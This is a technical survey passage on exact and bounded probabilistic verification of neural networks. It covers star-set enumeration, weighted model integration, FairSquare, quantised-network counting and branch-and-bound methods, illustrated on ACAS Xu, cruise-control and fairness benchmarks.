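The number of stars can grow quickly because every star passes through the network again at each time step, and the network can split it. If each star split in two every time, there would be 1,024 stars after 10 steps and more than a billion after 30. Stars don't split in a linear system without a network, so one star per time step is enough. Tran and colleagues have analysed such systems with up to 10,000 dimensions.

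ProbStar Temporal Logic is a language for stating what should happen over a limited number of time steps, using linear conditions joined by "and", "or", "not", "next", "always" and "eventually". All the stars along one path share the same random coefficients, which describe the starting state, so conditions at different times become inequalities on the same variables, which the program can combine.

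Tran's main example is the car with learned cruise control mentioned earlier. The safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed. The formula is true if the car is too close at some step between 0 and T and remains too close for the next five steps. For T = 10, there are 11 possible starting steps, and each gives a convex set of coefficients.

These 11 sets overlap, so adding their probabilities would overcount. Tran uses inclusion–exclusion, which adds the probabilities of single sets, subtracts those of the intersections of pairs, adds those of triples, and so on. This takes up to 2,047 terms for T = 10 and over two billion for T = 30. StarV can instead compute lower and upper bounds with less computation.

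This formula also allows an exact shortcut. If each set requires the car to be at a safe distance just before the starting step, two sets can overlap only if they start at least seven steps apart. For T = 10, that leaves 21 terms, made up of 11 single sets and 10 pairs.

The published probabilities for this example can't all be right if the three runs used the same settings. They are about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 1.9% for T = 20 and 1.2% for T = 30. Anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so the probability can't fall as T increases.

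Tran and colleagues tested another cruise-control property over 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The result was 0.9512 each time, which is more likely to be the probability of the input box than a sign of a failure rate of almost 5%. If the two cars' positions and speeds vary, and the box ends 2.5 standard deviations from each mean, its probability is 0.98758⁴, or 0.9512. In the results from NeuroSymbolic, the competing tool, the property held with a comfortable margin throughout, so the true failure rate inside the box is probably zero.

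StarV took 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50, while NeuroSymbolic took 13 and 357 seconds. StarV's time increased by a factor of 16, far less than it would have if the number of stars had doubled at every step.

### Larger networks

StarV can also verify VGG16, a large image classifier, when up to 3,000 pixels vary slightly. However, this is a yes/no check that doesn't use ProbStars or compute a probability.

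Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present a related tool with a probabilistic mode for networks too large for exact analysis. This mode uses conformal inference, a statistical method that runs the network on sampled inputs and constructs a set that should contain a new output with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. It works with any architecture, and its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process the samples. NNV3 also has an exact mode based on star sets, but its general definition of a star doesn't include a probability distribution.

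## What if the network is one part of a larger probabilistic program?

In most software, other code prepares a network's inputs and acts on its output. If that code consists of random draws, linear arithmetic and branches on linear conditions, the exact method extends to the whole program.

### Paths and activation patterns

A path is one set of outcomes for all the branches in a program. Along a path, every variable is an affine function of the random draws, and every branch adds a linear inequality. An activation pattern adds one more inequality per neuron. The probability of an event is therefore a sum over pairs,

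P(event) = Σ_π Σ_z ∫ φ(u) du,

where π runs over the paths and z over the activation patterns. Each integral covers the draws u that follow path π, produce pattern z and lead to the event.

For example, let a program draw u and v uniformly between 0 and 1 and call the two-input network f from earlier sections. The first input is x₁ = u. The second is x₂ = (1 + v)/2 if u > 3/4, and x₂ = v otherwise. With two paths and four triangles there are eight pairs, which contribute these amounts to P(f > 1/2):

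| Path | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 3/4 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u > 3/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | empty | empty |

The total is 5/32, or about 0.156. The two inputs are dependent, because x₂ tends to be larger when x₁ is large. Treating them as independent, even with the correct distribution for each, would give 15/128, or about 0.117. The sum over pairs preserves the dependence because all its inequalities refer to the same draws, u and v.

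A branch after the network works the same way, because the output is also an affine function of the draws within each pair. If the program raises an alarm only when f > 1/2 and u > 3/4, the probability of an alarm is 1/8.

### Weighted model integration

Weighted model integration (WMI) is a general form of this calculation, which Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck presented in 2015. It starts from a logical formula Δ and a weight function w. The formula combines true/false variables and linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The weight function plays the role of the density, though its total need not be 1. Then

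WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫ w_μ(x) dx.

Here μ runs over the truth assignments that satisfy Δ and are arithmetically possible. Each assignment makes every Boolean variable and every inequality either true or false. The integral covers the real values x that agree with μ, and w_μ is the weight function under μ. The probability of Γ given Δ is WMI(Γ ∧ Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w), where ∧ means "and".

Morettin and colleagues encode a ReLU neuron with preactivation h and output y as

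h = w·x + b, and y = h if h > 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

In this line, w stands for the neuron's weights. Each truth assignment fixes both members of a pair, the activation pattern (whether h > 0 for each neuron) and the outcome of every program branch. Because x determines h and y, the integral runs only over the random variables.

Decision trees, random forests and many population models have similar encodings, so a single formula can contain several kinds of model. The method compares two runs of a network by adding a second copy of the formula with renamed variables. It can then compute how often two similar people receive the same decision, or how often raising one input raises the output.

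### What the WMI verifier handled

In their first test, Morettin and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons. The network used a simulated person's working hours, experience and hourly wage to predict whether that person earned more than $35,000 a year. The population model was a density estimation tree, which splits the input space into boxes and gives each box a constant density.

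They computed several exact probabilities during training. When women were underpaid in the training data, demographic parity fell sharply as accuracy rose, even though sex was not an input to the network. A network trained on unbiased data was also about 90% accurate, but in about 20% of comparisons its predictions violated the rule that a higher hourly wage should mean a higher predicted income.

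The larger tests used three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each of 100 test points, the verifier checked whether the predicted class changed with a probability of more than 10% within a distance ε of the point. Identifying stable neurons first reduced the average time at ε = 0.1 from 276 to 71 seconds. At ε = 0.2, the results were:

| Result | Test points | Average time |
|---|---|---|
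| Class never changes | 72 | 100 seconds |
| Changes with probability below 10% | 16 | 27 minutes |
| Changes with probability above 10% | 12 | 84 minutes |

Dividing the problem into 16 parts and stopping once the total passed 10% reduced the last running time to 46 minutes, but stopping early gives only a lower bound on the probability.

These times are long for a network of this size. The average-case formula gives about 150,000 regions for 96 neurons and three inputs, which would take Hyperlyve about 30 seconds at the speed it reached on ACAS Xu. The comparison is rough, because Hyperlyve doesn't integrate and the WMI verifier must also split regions wherever the population density changes. Still, the general-purpose solver probably accounts for much of the WMI verifier's running time.

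The same verifier measured how often the network disagreed with a random forest of eight trees. At ε = 0.1, the 12 test points with more than 10% disagreement took 83 minutes on average. Few specialised tools could make this comparison, since most accept only one type of model.

### FairSquare

An earlier system treated the population model itself as a program. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, illustrate it with a hiring decision. The population program draws three independent Gaussian values:

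- an ethnicity score with mean 0 and standard deviation 10
- a college rank with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where lower is better
- years of experience with mean 10 and standard deviation 5

If the ethnicity score is above 10, the person belongs to a protected minority and the program adds 5 to the college rank. The decision program does not use the ethnicity score and hires anyone whose rank is at most 5 or whose experience minus rank is above −5.

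The computed hiring rates are about 9.0% for the minority and 18.6% for everyone else. Their ratio is 0.48, far below the required 0.9. If the decision program multiplies experience by five before subtracting the rank, the rates become about 82% and 87%, and the ratio rises to 0.95.

FairSquare reaches the same verdicts without computing exact values. It joins the two programs into one formula, whose solutions form a region in the space of random draws. A solver looks for a box inside that region, since the probability of a box is easy to compute when the draws are independent. FairSquare adds this probability to a running total, excludes the box, and looks for another. The total is always a lower bound on the region's probability, and doing the same outside the region gives an upper bound.

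FairSquare's boxes fill a region slowly when its boundaries are slanted. In a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, the largest square that fits into the right angle covers half the area and leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape. If each leftover triangle is filled the same way, 127 squares over seven rounds still leave 0.8% of the area uncovered, while the exact formula takes one multiplication. FairSquare's bounds converge to the exact probability, but in general no finite number of boxes reaches it.

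FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 fairness problems within its 15-minute limits. It solved those for networks with two inputs and one or two hidden neurons under all three population models, but failed under all three with three inputs and two hidden neurons. In the easiest of these failed cases, it could show only that the fairness ratio was between 0.03 and 675. Boetius and colleagues later used branch and bound to solve, in under a minute, problems that FairSquare couldn't.

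*Quantifying Program Bias* also tried PSI, a tool that looks for exact symbolic answers. PSI could solve most of the decision trees, whose conditions compare one variable with a constant. Conditions that involve several variables, as in neural networks, often led to integrals without a closed form.

### Running a network on symbols

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of numbers. At each branch, it follows both outcomes and records the condition that leads to each. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies this to ReLU networks by translating them into ordinary programs. Each neuron becomes an if-statement, so the activation pattern is part of the execution path.

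Unlike a ReLU network's output, which is continuous, a program's output can jump at a branch. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022) has to work around these jumps because it trains networks inside programs, and training normally requires derivatives. The jumps don't complicate an exact probability calculation, since each path is integrated separately.

*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) presents SpaceScanner, a tool that bounds probabilities without having to explore every path. It runs the network on concrete inputs and collects the inequalities for each response, rejecting inputs whose response it has already seen. It then computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of each set of inequalities. The overall bounds tighten as it explores more paths. The probability of the unexplored paths counts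 only towards the upper bound, like that of the stars that StarV drops.

*On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues) argues for symbolic analysis because statistical methods may underestimate the effect of rare inputs. Choosing concrete inputs at random would also tend to miss low-probability regions, but the upper bound would still account for them. But the method is slow. Boetius and colleagues report that SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on a robustness study of ACAS Xu.

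### Counting inputs to a quantised network

Small devices often run quantised networks, which round every value to a fixed number of binary digits. The inputs then have finitely many possible values, so a sum replaces the integral. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of an error is the number of misclassified inputs divided by the total.

Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, count these inputs with a tool called VerQ2. It converts all values to whole numbers and turns rounding into inequalities. With d digits after the binary point, a product e rounds to n exactly when

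2^d n − 2^(d−1) ≤ e < 2^d n + 2^(d−1).

Each neuron has three cases instead of two because its output can also reach the largest number the format allows. The count therefore includes the effects of rounding and overflow, which an analysis with real numbers leaves out.

In one example, two of the 22 inputs to networks that detect Parkinson's disease could vary, which gave 1,089 possible combinations of values. One network misclassified 12 of them and another misclassified 273. A computer could try all 1,089, but the main tests varied 11 inputs at once, which allows billions of combinations. In one of these tests, VerQ2 found exactly 374 errors among 2.95 billion combinations, or about 1.3 in 10 million.

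VerQ2 returned an exact count of misclassified inputs in 119 of 160 tests. The count was zero in 114 of these, which a yes/no verifier could also have proved, and non-zero in only five. In the remaining 41 tests, VerQ2 found only a lower bound. Its final counting step uses a solver to find misclassified inputs one at a time, so it is slow when there are many.

### How the cases multiply

A program with ten paths and a network with 1,000 activation regions can require up to 10,000 integrals. Passing the network's output to a second network with 1,000 regions raises the limit to 10 million, and a third such network raises it to 10 billion. A population model with many pieces multiplies the number again.

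Many of these combinations are usually empty. Two networks in sequence, with only linear steps between them, are equivalent to one deeper network. With five random inputs, doubling the neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 32, not 1,000, according to the average-case estimate. If the program draws new random numbers between the calls, the input dimension also grows, which adds regions and makes each integral harder.

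The number of regions is easier to predict when the program compares two independent runs of the same network. Every region of the first run can occur with every region of the second, so 1,000 regions become a million pairs, in twice as many dimensions. Requiring the two inputs to be close together removes many of these pairs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, convert a network into a finite set of affine functions and use this set to check neural controllers over a limited number of steps. A probability calculation could likewise enumerate the regions once and reuse the list each time the program calls the network. It would still have to intersect the regions with the inequalities from earlier steps and integrate over every non-empty intersection.

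### Program features that break exactness

Multiplying two random variables produces curved boundaries, so the pieces are no longer polytopes. For example, if u and v are uniform between 0 and 1, then

P(uv > 1/2) = (1 − ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.153.

This has a closed form, but it is irrational, so no finite set of polytopes with rational corners has exactly this area. FairSquare accepts polynomial inequalities, but it only narrows its bounds around the answer.

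A random draw can cause the same problem. Drawing y uniformly between 0 and u is equivalent to setting y = uv, with v uniform between 0 and 1, and the density of y, 1/u, isn't a polynomial. A Gaussian whose mean depends on an earlier variable is easier to handle. The program can draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and then add the variable, which keeps the inequalities linear. If the standard deviation depends on an earlier variable instead, the program has to multiply two random variables.

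Most Gaussian integrals over polytopes have no closed form, so exact WMI solvers mostly require piecewise polynomials. For programs that exact integration can't handle, *SYMPAIS* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou) combines symbolic analysis with importance sampling.

Loops with a fixed number of repetitions cause no problem in principle, because each repetition can be written out in full. A loop without a limit can have infinitely many paths. If it continues with probability 1/2 after each pass, stopping the analysis after 20 passes leaves out a probability of about one in a million, so the result is an interval of that width. If the loop only redraws its values until they meet a condition, the exact answer is still a conditional probability, which is the ratio of two finite sums.

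## When is it better to stop before every region is visited?

Many questions about a probability can be answered without its exact value. If a safety rule allows a failure rate of up to 5%, it is enough to know that the rate lies between 1% and 3%. Branch and bound computes such an interval and narrows it until the question can be answered, which can happen long before a full enumeration would finish.

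### Bounds on every case

The program divides the inputs into cases, called branches. For each branch it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the input falls in the branch and the output falls in the target set. The sum of the lower bounds is a lower bound on the whole probability, and the sum of the upper bounds is an upper bound. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Stop if the two sums settle the question.
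2. Otherwise, pick the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.
3. Split that branch in two and compute bounds for both parts.

Boetius and colleagues split the input box, so every branch is a smaller box. Wang and Tsiotras split on the sign of a neuron's preactivation, so one branch contains the inputs where the neuron is active and the other contains the rest.

Both programs bound the network's output with a standard method, CROWN, or a close variant. If a preactivation h ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then ReLU(h) lies below the line u(h − l)/(u − l) and above both 0 and h. Replacing every unstable neuron with such lines gives two affine functions that enclose f on the branch. Stable neurons need no replacement, so the bounds tighten as more neurons become stable.

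### Splitting the input box

In the two-input example with uniform inputs, P(f > 1/2) is 3/32, or about 0.094. Suppose the program cuts every undecided square into four:

| Side of the smallest squares | Squares inside the target | Undecided squares | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 3 | 0.063 to 0.109 |

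The program can stop at the third row when checking whether the probability is below 0.2, but it has to continue past the fourth row to check whether the probability is below 0.1.

An undecided box has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to its probability, so the box with the largest gap between bounds is the most probable one. The main advantage of this approach is that a box's probability is a simple product when the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated Gaussians, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network that produces them from independent Gaussians.

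The undecided boxes lie along the boundary of the set of inputs that reach the target. With d input variables, this boundary has d − 1 dimensions. Halving the boxes' side lengths therefore roughly halves the undecided probability, but it takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes. That factor is 2 for two variables, 16 for five and 256 for nine.

Which side the program cuts also matters. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Boetius and colleagues prefer to try each possible cut with quick interval arithmetic and choose the one that improves the output bounds most. On 18 fairness problems with a 15-minute limit, the longest-side rule solved 8 and their rule solved all 18. But their proof that the bounds converge doesn't cover this rule, because it might go on forever without cutting one of the inputs. Cutting the longest side at every tenth split fixes this and was only slightly slower.

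The proof also assumes that the output has no point mass at the edge of the target. Boetius and colleagues call this only mildly restrictive because the threshold can be raised slightly, but doing so can change the answer a lot, as it does at f = 0 in the two-input example.

### An hour on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues computed bounds on how often three ACAS Xu networks violate property 2 when inputs are uniform over the property's box. They compared these bounds with results from two earlier programs, ProVe_SLR and ε-ProVe. ProVe_SLR also splits boxes, but continues until it has an exact value. ε-ProVe uses sampling to compute an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.

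| Method | Network 4-3 | Network 4-9 | Network 5-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound, 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Branch and bound, 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Branch and bound, 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| ProVe_SLR (exact) | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |
| ε-ProVe (upper bound) | 3.61% in 65 s | 0.73% in 20 s | 4.52% in 57 s |

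After an hour, branch and bound had narrowed all three intervals to less than 0.7 percentage points, while ProVe_SLR needed at least four and a half hours. If anything, the hardware favored ProVe_SLR, because its developers timed it on a much newer processor and a graphics card, while branch and bound ran on a four-core processor from 2013.

However, ProVe_SLR is a slow exact method. Its boxes, like FairSquare's, can't completely fill a slanted region, so its answer is presumably exact only down to some fixed resolution, and reaching that resolution takes a huge number of boxes. StarV's exact runs on property 2 finished within an hour for seven of the nine networks listed earlier, although those runs had 16 cores, Gaussian inputs and different networks. Someone willing to wait an hour for bounds on an ACAS Xu network may do better to enumerate the regions.

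Extra time narrows the interval slowly. With five inputs, six times as much computation should narrow it by a factor of 6^(1/4), or about 1.6, according to the argument about box sizes. Between ten minutes and one hour, the actual factors were 1.6, 2.3 and 1.3. At the predicted rate, narrowing the interval for network 4-3 by another factor of ten would take 10,000 hours. Enumeration doesn't slow down like this, because it ends when it has visited the last region.

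Box splitting is therefore best for thresholds that are far from the true value. Within ten seconds, the program showed that all three violation rates are below 5%. To compare the rates with 1%, it needed at most a minute for network 5-8 and at most ten minutes for 4-9. It needed more than ten minutes for 4-3, because the true rate is only 0.43 percentage points above the threshold. Some properties are much harder, and after an hour the bounds were still 0% to 30% for property 7 on network 1-9 and 0% to 15% for property 8 on network 2-9.

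ε-ProVe's upper bound beat the one-minute bound of Boetius and colleagues on 20 of the 36 networks tested, though it comes with only statistical confidence. For the probability alone, ordinary sampling is better than either. With 100,000 samples, the standard error for network 4-3 is about 0.04 points.

ε-ProVe is more useful for finding out where the safe inputs are, because it also produces a list of boxes. According to Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, that list can be very fragmented because it comes from a single decision tree. Their program, RF-ProVe, takes candidate boxes from many randomised trees and tests each one with fresh samples. It accepts a box only if all n samples give the desired output, where n is at least ln δ / ln R. With R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, for example, 688 successful samples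 show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the box is correct. Up to 1% of an accepted box may still be unsafe, so such a list can't rule out rare failures.

### Fairness questions

Early stopping suits demographic parity because the test compares a ratio of approval rates with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, one group's approval rate lies between 29% and 31%, and the other's lies between 39% and 41%. The ratio is then at most 31/39, or about 0.795, so the network fails and the remaining regions don't need to be visited.

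Boetius and colleagues tested this on the small income-prediction networks from FairSquare's benchmark. FairSquare solved 14 of the 18 problems within 15 minutes. On those 14, its median time was 44 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for branch and bound.

The original population models allow impossible values, such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, one network that had passed demographic parity under two of the models failed under both. Most problems became easier, but one that had taken 56 seconds no longer finished within 15 minutes. They suggest that the network's decision boundary is complicated in an area that the restriction made more probable.

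Their income-prediction networks, based on census data, are a harder benchmark and use one to eight attributes per person. All the attributes are discrete, so a program can in principle evaluate the network on every possible person. This was faster than branch and bound only for networks with up to three attributes. With seven attributes there are 31 million possible people, and branch and bound took 22 minutes. With eight there are 2.4 billion, and it didn't finish within an hour. All seven networks that it finished checking, each with ten hidden neurons, were unfair.

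With four attributes, box splitting took about as long on networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons as on small ones. The number of boxes depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which extra neurons don't necessarily complicate. But extra neurons usually add activation regions, so box splitting has a clear advantage over enumeration for wide networks with few inputs and a simple boundary.

### Splitting on neurons

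Neuron splitting settles the two-input example in two splits. At the start, both neurons are unstable and the bounds on P(f > 1/2) are 0 and 1/2. Then:

- Splitting on the first neuron settles the branch where it is inactive, because f is never positive there. In the other branch f is at most x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the bounds become 0 and 1/8.
- Splitting that branch on the second neuron leaves no unstable neurons. The two parts contribute exactly 1/16 and 1/32, which gives 3/32.

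The last two branches are the top and right triangles. The program never had to separate the bottom triangle from the left one.

In Wang and Tsiotras's program BaB-prob, a branch is a list of sign conditions on neurons. The program has affine bounds on f and on every preactivation over the branch. The lower bound on the branch's probability is the probability that f's affine lower bound is positive and that the affine bounds guarantee every sign condition. The upper bound is the probability that f's affine upper bound is positive and that the affine bounds allow each sign condition. Both sets of conditions are linear inequalities in the inputs, so each probability bound is the probability of one polytope.

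BaB-prob turns into full enumeration if it never stops early. This happens whenever the true probability equals the threshold η exactly, because no incomplete set of branches can then show whether the probability reaches η. Once a branch has no unstable neurons, no ReLU needs replacing, so the affine bounds equal the true functions. Both polytopes are then the part of an activation region that maps into the target, and both probability bounds equal its region mass. A network has finitely many neurons, so every branch eventually reaches this state or has equal probability bounds sooner. The total is then the sum over polytopes, except that some regions may still be merged.

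Wang and Tsiotras compare two rules for choosing the next neuron to split. The first always takes an unstable neuron from the earliest layer that has one. That neuron's preactivation is exactly affine on the branch, so the split adds no imprecision, much as in star splitting. The second estimates which split would most improve the bounds on f, and skips neurons whose sign would remain unclear for more than 1% of the inputs. The first rule usually worked better on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, the second needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

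### Inputs or neurons?

Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with the box-splitting program of Boetius and colleagues. In each case, the programs had 120 seconds to determine whether a network meets a specification with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian input noise. The table gives the share of cases that each program settled.

| Network | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons, earliest layer first | Splitting neurons by estimated gain |
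|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (language) | 30 | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 52% | 57% |

With 784 inputs, cutting each side of the box once would produce 2^784 boxes. On the six-layer digit network, the baseline method PROVEN, which bounds the probability once without splitting the inputs, also settled 23% of cases. Splitting therefore seems not to have helped there.

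With five inputs, boxes shrink quickly enough to make many neurons stable at once. This probably explains the result on ACAS Xu, where BaB-prob must handle up to 300 neurons one at a time. But the control tasks show that boxes don't always do better when the input dimension is low.

### Completeness and sampled probabilities

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is complete, meaning that it always reaches the right verdict in finite time. The proof assumes exact branch probabilities. In the experiments, the program estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, because integrating a Gaussian over a polytope in many dimensions is slow. The tested version's verdicts are therefore statistical and can be wrong.

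The program aimed for 99.99% confidence. By the paper's formula, a lower bound must then exceed the 0.95 threshold by about 0.3 percentage points if a single branch holds all the probability. The margin rises to about 1.3 points if the probability is spread over many small branches, because each branch has its own sampling error. More splitting tightens the bounds but makes their sum noisier. If the true probability is very close to the threshold, even a full enumeration can't determine which side it is on at this confidence without more samples.

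Over 99.5% of the settled cases reached 99.99% confidence, so the success rates in the table are barely affected. The more serious problem is that ordinary sampling could have answered the same questions. Running the network on 100,000 random inputs gives the same confidence without any branching, whenever the estimate is at least 0.3 percentage points from the threshold. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to get the correct answers for their first 60 tests. BaB-prob would offer something that sampling can't if it used certified bounds on the Gaussian integrals.

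With such integrals, neuron splitting would suit networks with many inputs and few unstable neurons, when the question is about a threshold and the answer must be guaranteed. It would also find rare failures better than splitting into boxes would, because it can isolate a thin polytope in a few splits.

### Boxes that follow the boundary

Li and colleagues keep the boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. Their program takes the most probable undecided box and runs the network on random inputs from it. If only some outputs are safe, it draws more samples and keeps mainly those with outputs near the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts the box repeatedly to separate different output values. Each leaf of the tree is a smaller box, and CROWN checks whether that box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Li and colleagues call the resulting boxes probabilistic hulls.

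The samples only determine where to cut. The bounds come from CROWN and box probabilities, so an unlucky sample slows the program but can't make the interval wrong.

The main test used property 2 on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. The hull method left 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points of probability undecided and took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, with filtering, left 4.6 to 12.0 points undecided and took 145 to 747 seconds. The hull method gave tighter bounds and was faster on every network, although it ran on a graphics card and ProbStar ran only on a CPU. Ordinary branch and bound hadn't finished on any of the nine networks after two hours.

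These intervals include the Gaussian tails, the roughly 1.3 points of probability that lie outside the property's box. Both methods seem to count all of it as undecided, so the hull method's gap for network 1-6 is only about 0.2 points inside the box.

The hull method is better at proving that a network is safe than at proving that it is unsafe. ProbStar's lower bound on the violation probability was at least as high as the hull method's on all nine networks. For network 3-7, ProbStar's lower bound was 0.23% and the hull method's was 0.01%, while StarV's exact value was 0.40%.

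StarV's exact runs on these networks took about 5 to 31 times as long as the hull method, on different hardware. The extra time is reasonable for getting a single probability instead of an interval several percentage points wide, but too much just to check whether the violation probability is below 10%. The hull method can also handle tanh networks, which have no linear regions to enumerate.

The bounds become much weaker with nine inputs. On the rocket-landing networks, the hull method finished in 13 to 34 seconds but left 8 to 65 percentage points of probability undecided. StarV's exact mode took up to 3.6 hours and found violation probabilities below one in ten million. The hull method's intervals are too wide to distinguish such a network from one that fails 5% of the time.

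### Why did branch and bound time out?

Three papers tested box splitting on ACAS Xu and came to very different conclusions about it. They set it different tasks.

| | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Bounds for property 2 | Is one inequality satisfied with probability 0.95? | Bounds for property 2 |
| Input density | Uniform on the box | Gaussian noise | Gaussian |
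| Cuts | Best estimated improvement | Program of Boetius and colleagues | Longest side |
| Stops when | Time runs out | The bounds settle the question | No undecided box has probability above 10⁻⁵ |
| Result | 0.2 to 0.6 points wide after an hour | 92% settled in 120 seconds | Not finished after two hours |

The stopping rule explains most of the disagreement. A threshold of 0.95 allows several percentage points of probability to remain undecided, whereas the rule of Li and colleagues makes the program keep cutting every box above a tiny size, even if the total bounds are already useful. "Timed out" means only that the program hadn't met this rule when time ran out. It had valid bounds throughout, but the paper doesn't list them for these networks.

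On tanh versions of the same networks, branch and bound narrowed the intervals to widths of 1.6 to 23 points within 30 minutes, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 for the hull method. Branch and bound met the stopping rule on two networks, after 17 and 24 minutes. Most of the undecided probability on those two lies in the Gaussian tails, and more splitting would not remove it.

The baseline also cut the longest side, the rule that solved only 8 of the 18 fairness problems. The input density could also matter, because a Gaussian puts more probability near the centre of the box, and the interval stays wide if the boundary passes through that area. Hardware is an unlikely explanation, since Li and colleagues had a modern graphics card. They show that boundary-following cuts beat a simple form of branch and bound, but they don't directly compare these cuts with the stronger form that Boetius and colleagues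 recommend.

### When the density is only partly known

All of these methods need a fully specified density. Goubault and Putot's method uses Dempster–Shafer theory and also works when the density is uncertain. The user assigns probabilities to intervals without specifying how the probability is distributed inside them. Each combination of intervals forms a box, which the method propagates through the network as a zonotope, a star set whose coefficients range independently between −1 and 1. When a neuron is unstable, the method encloses the possible outputs in a larger zonotope instead of splitting.

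The final step is to add up the probabilities of the boxes. The lower bound, called the belief, includes only the boxes whose outputs certainly lie in the target. The upper bound, called the plausibility, also includes the boxes whose outputs might lie in it.

Suppose we know only that the inputs in the two-input example are independent, and that each lies between 0 and 0.7 with probability 0.7 and between 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.3.

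| First input | Second input | Probability | Is f > 1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.09 | always |
| low | high | 0.21 | sometimes |
| high | low | 0.21 | never |
| low | low | 0.49 | never |

The probability that f exceeds 1/2 is therefore between 0.09 and 0.30. Unlike in branch and bound, smaller boxes wouldn't narrow this range, because the user hasn't said how the 0.21 probability is distributed within its box. An exact sum could give a single number only if someone invented a density for each interval.

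When the inputs do have a known density, the method has to approximate it with intervals, which causes part of the gap. Finer intervals reduce that part, but ten intervals for each of five inputs already make 100,000 boxes. Goubault and Putot report a better balance of precision and speed than earlier probabilistic methods on benchmarks that include ACAS Xu.

The inputs' independence may also be uncertain. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses imprecise copulas, which describe dependence that is only partly known. If nothing is known about the dependence in the example, the probability that f exceeds 1/2 can be anything from 0 to 0.30, because the two inputs might never be high together or might always be high together.
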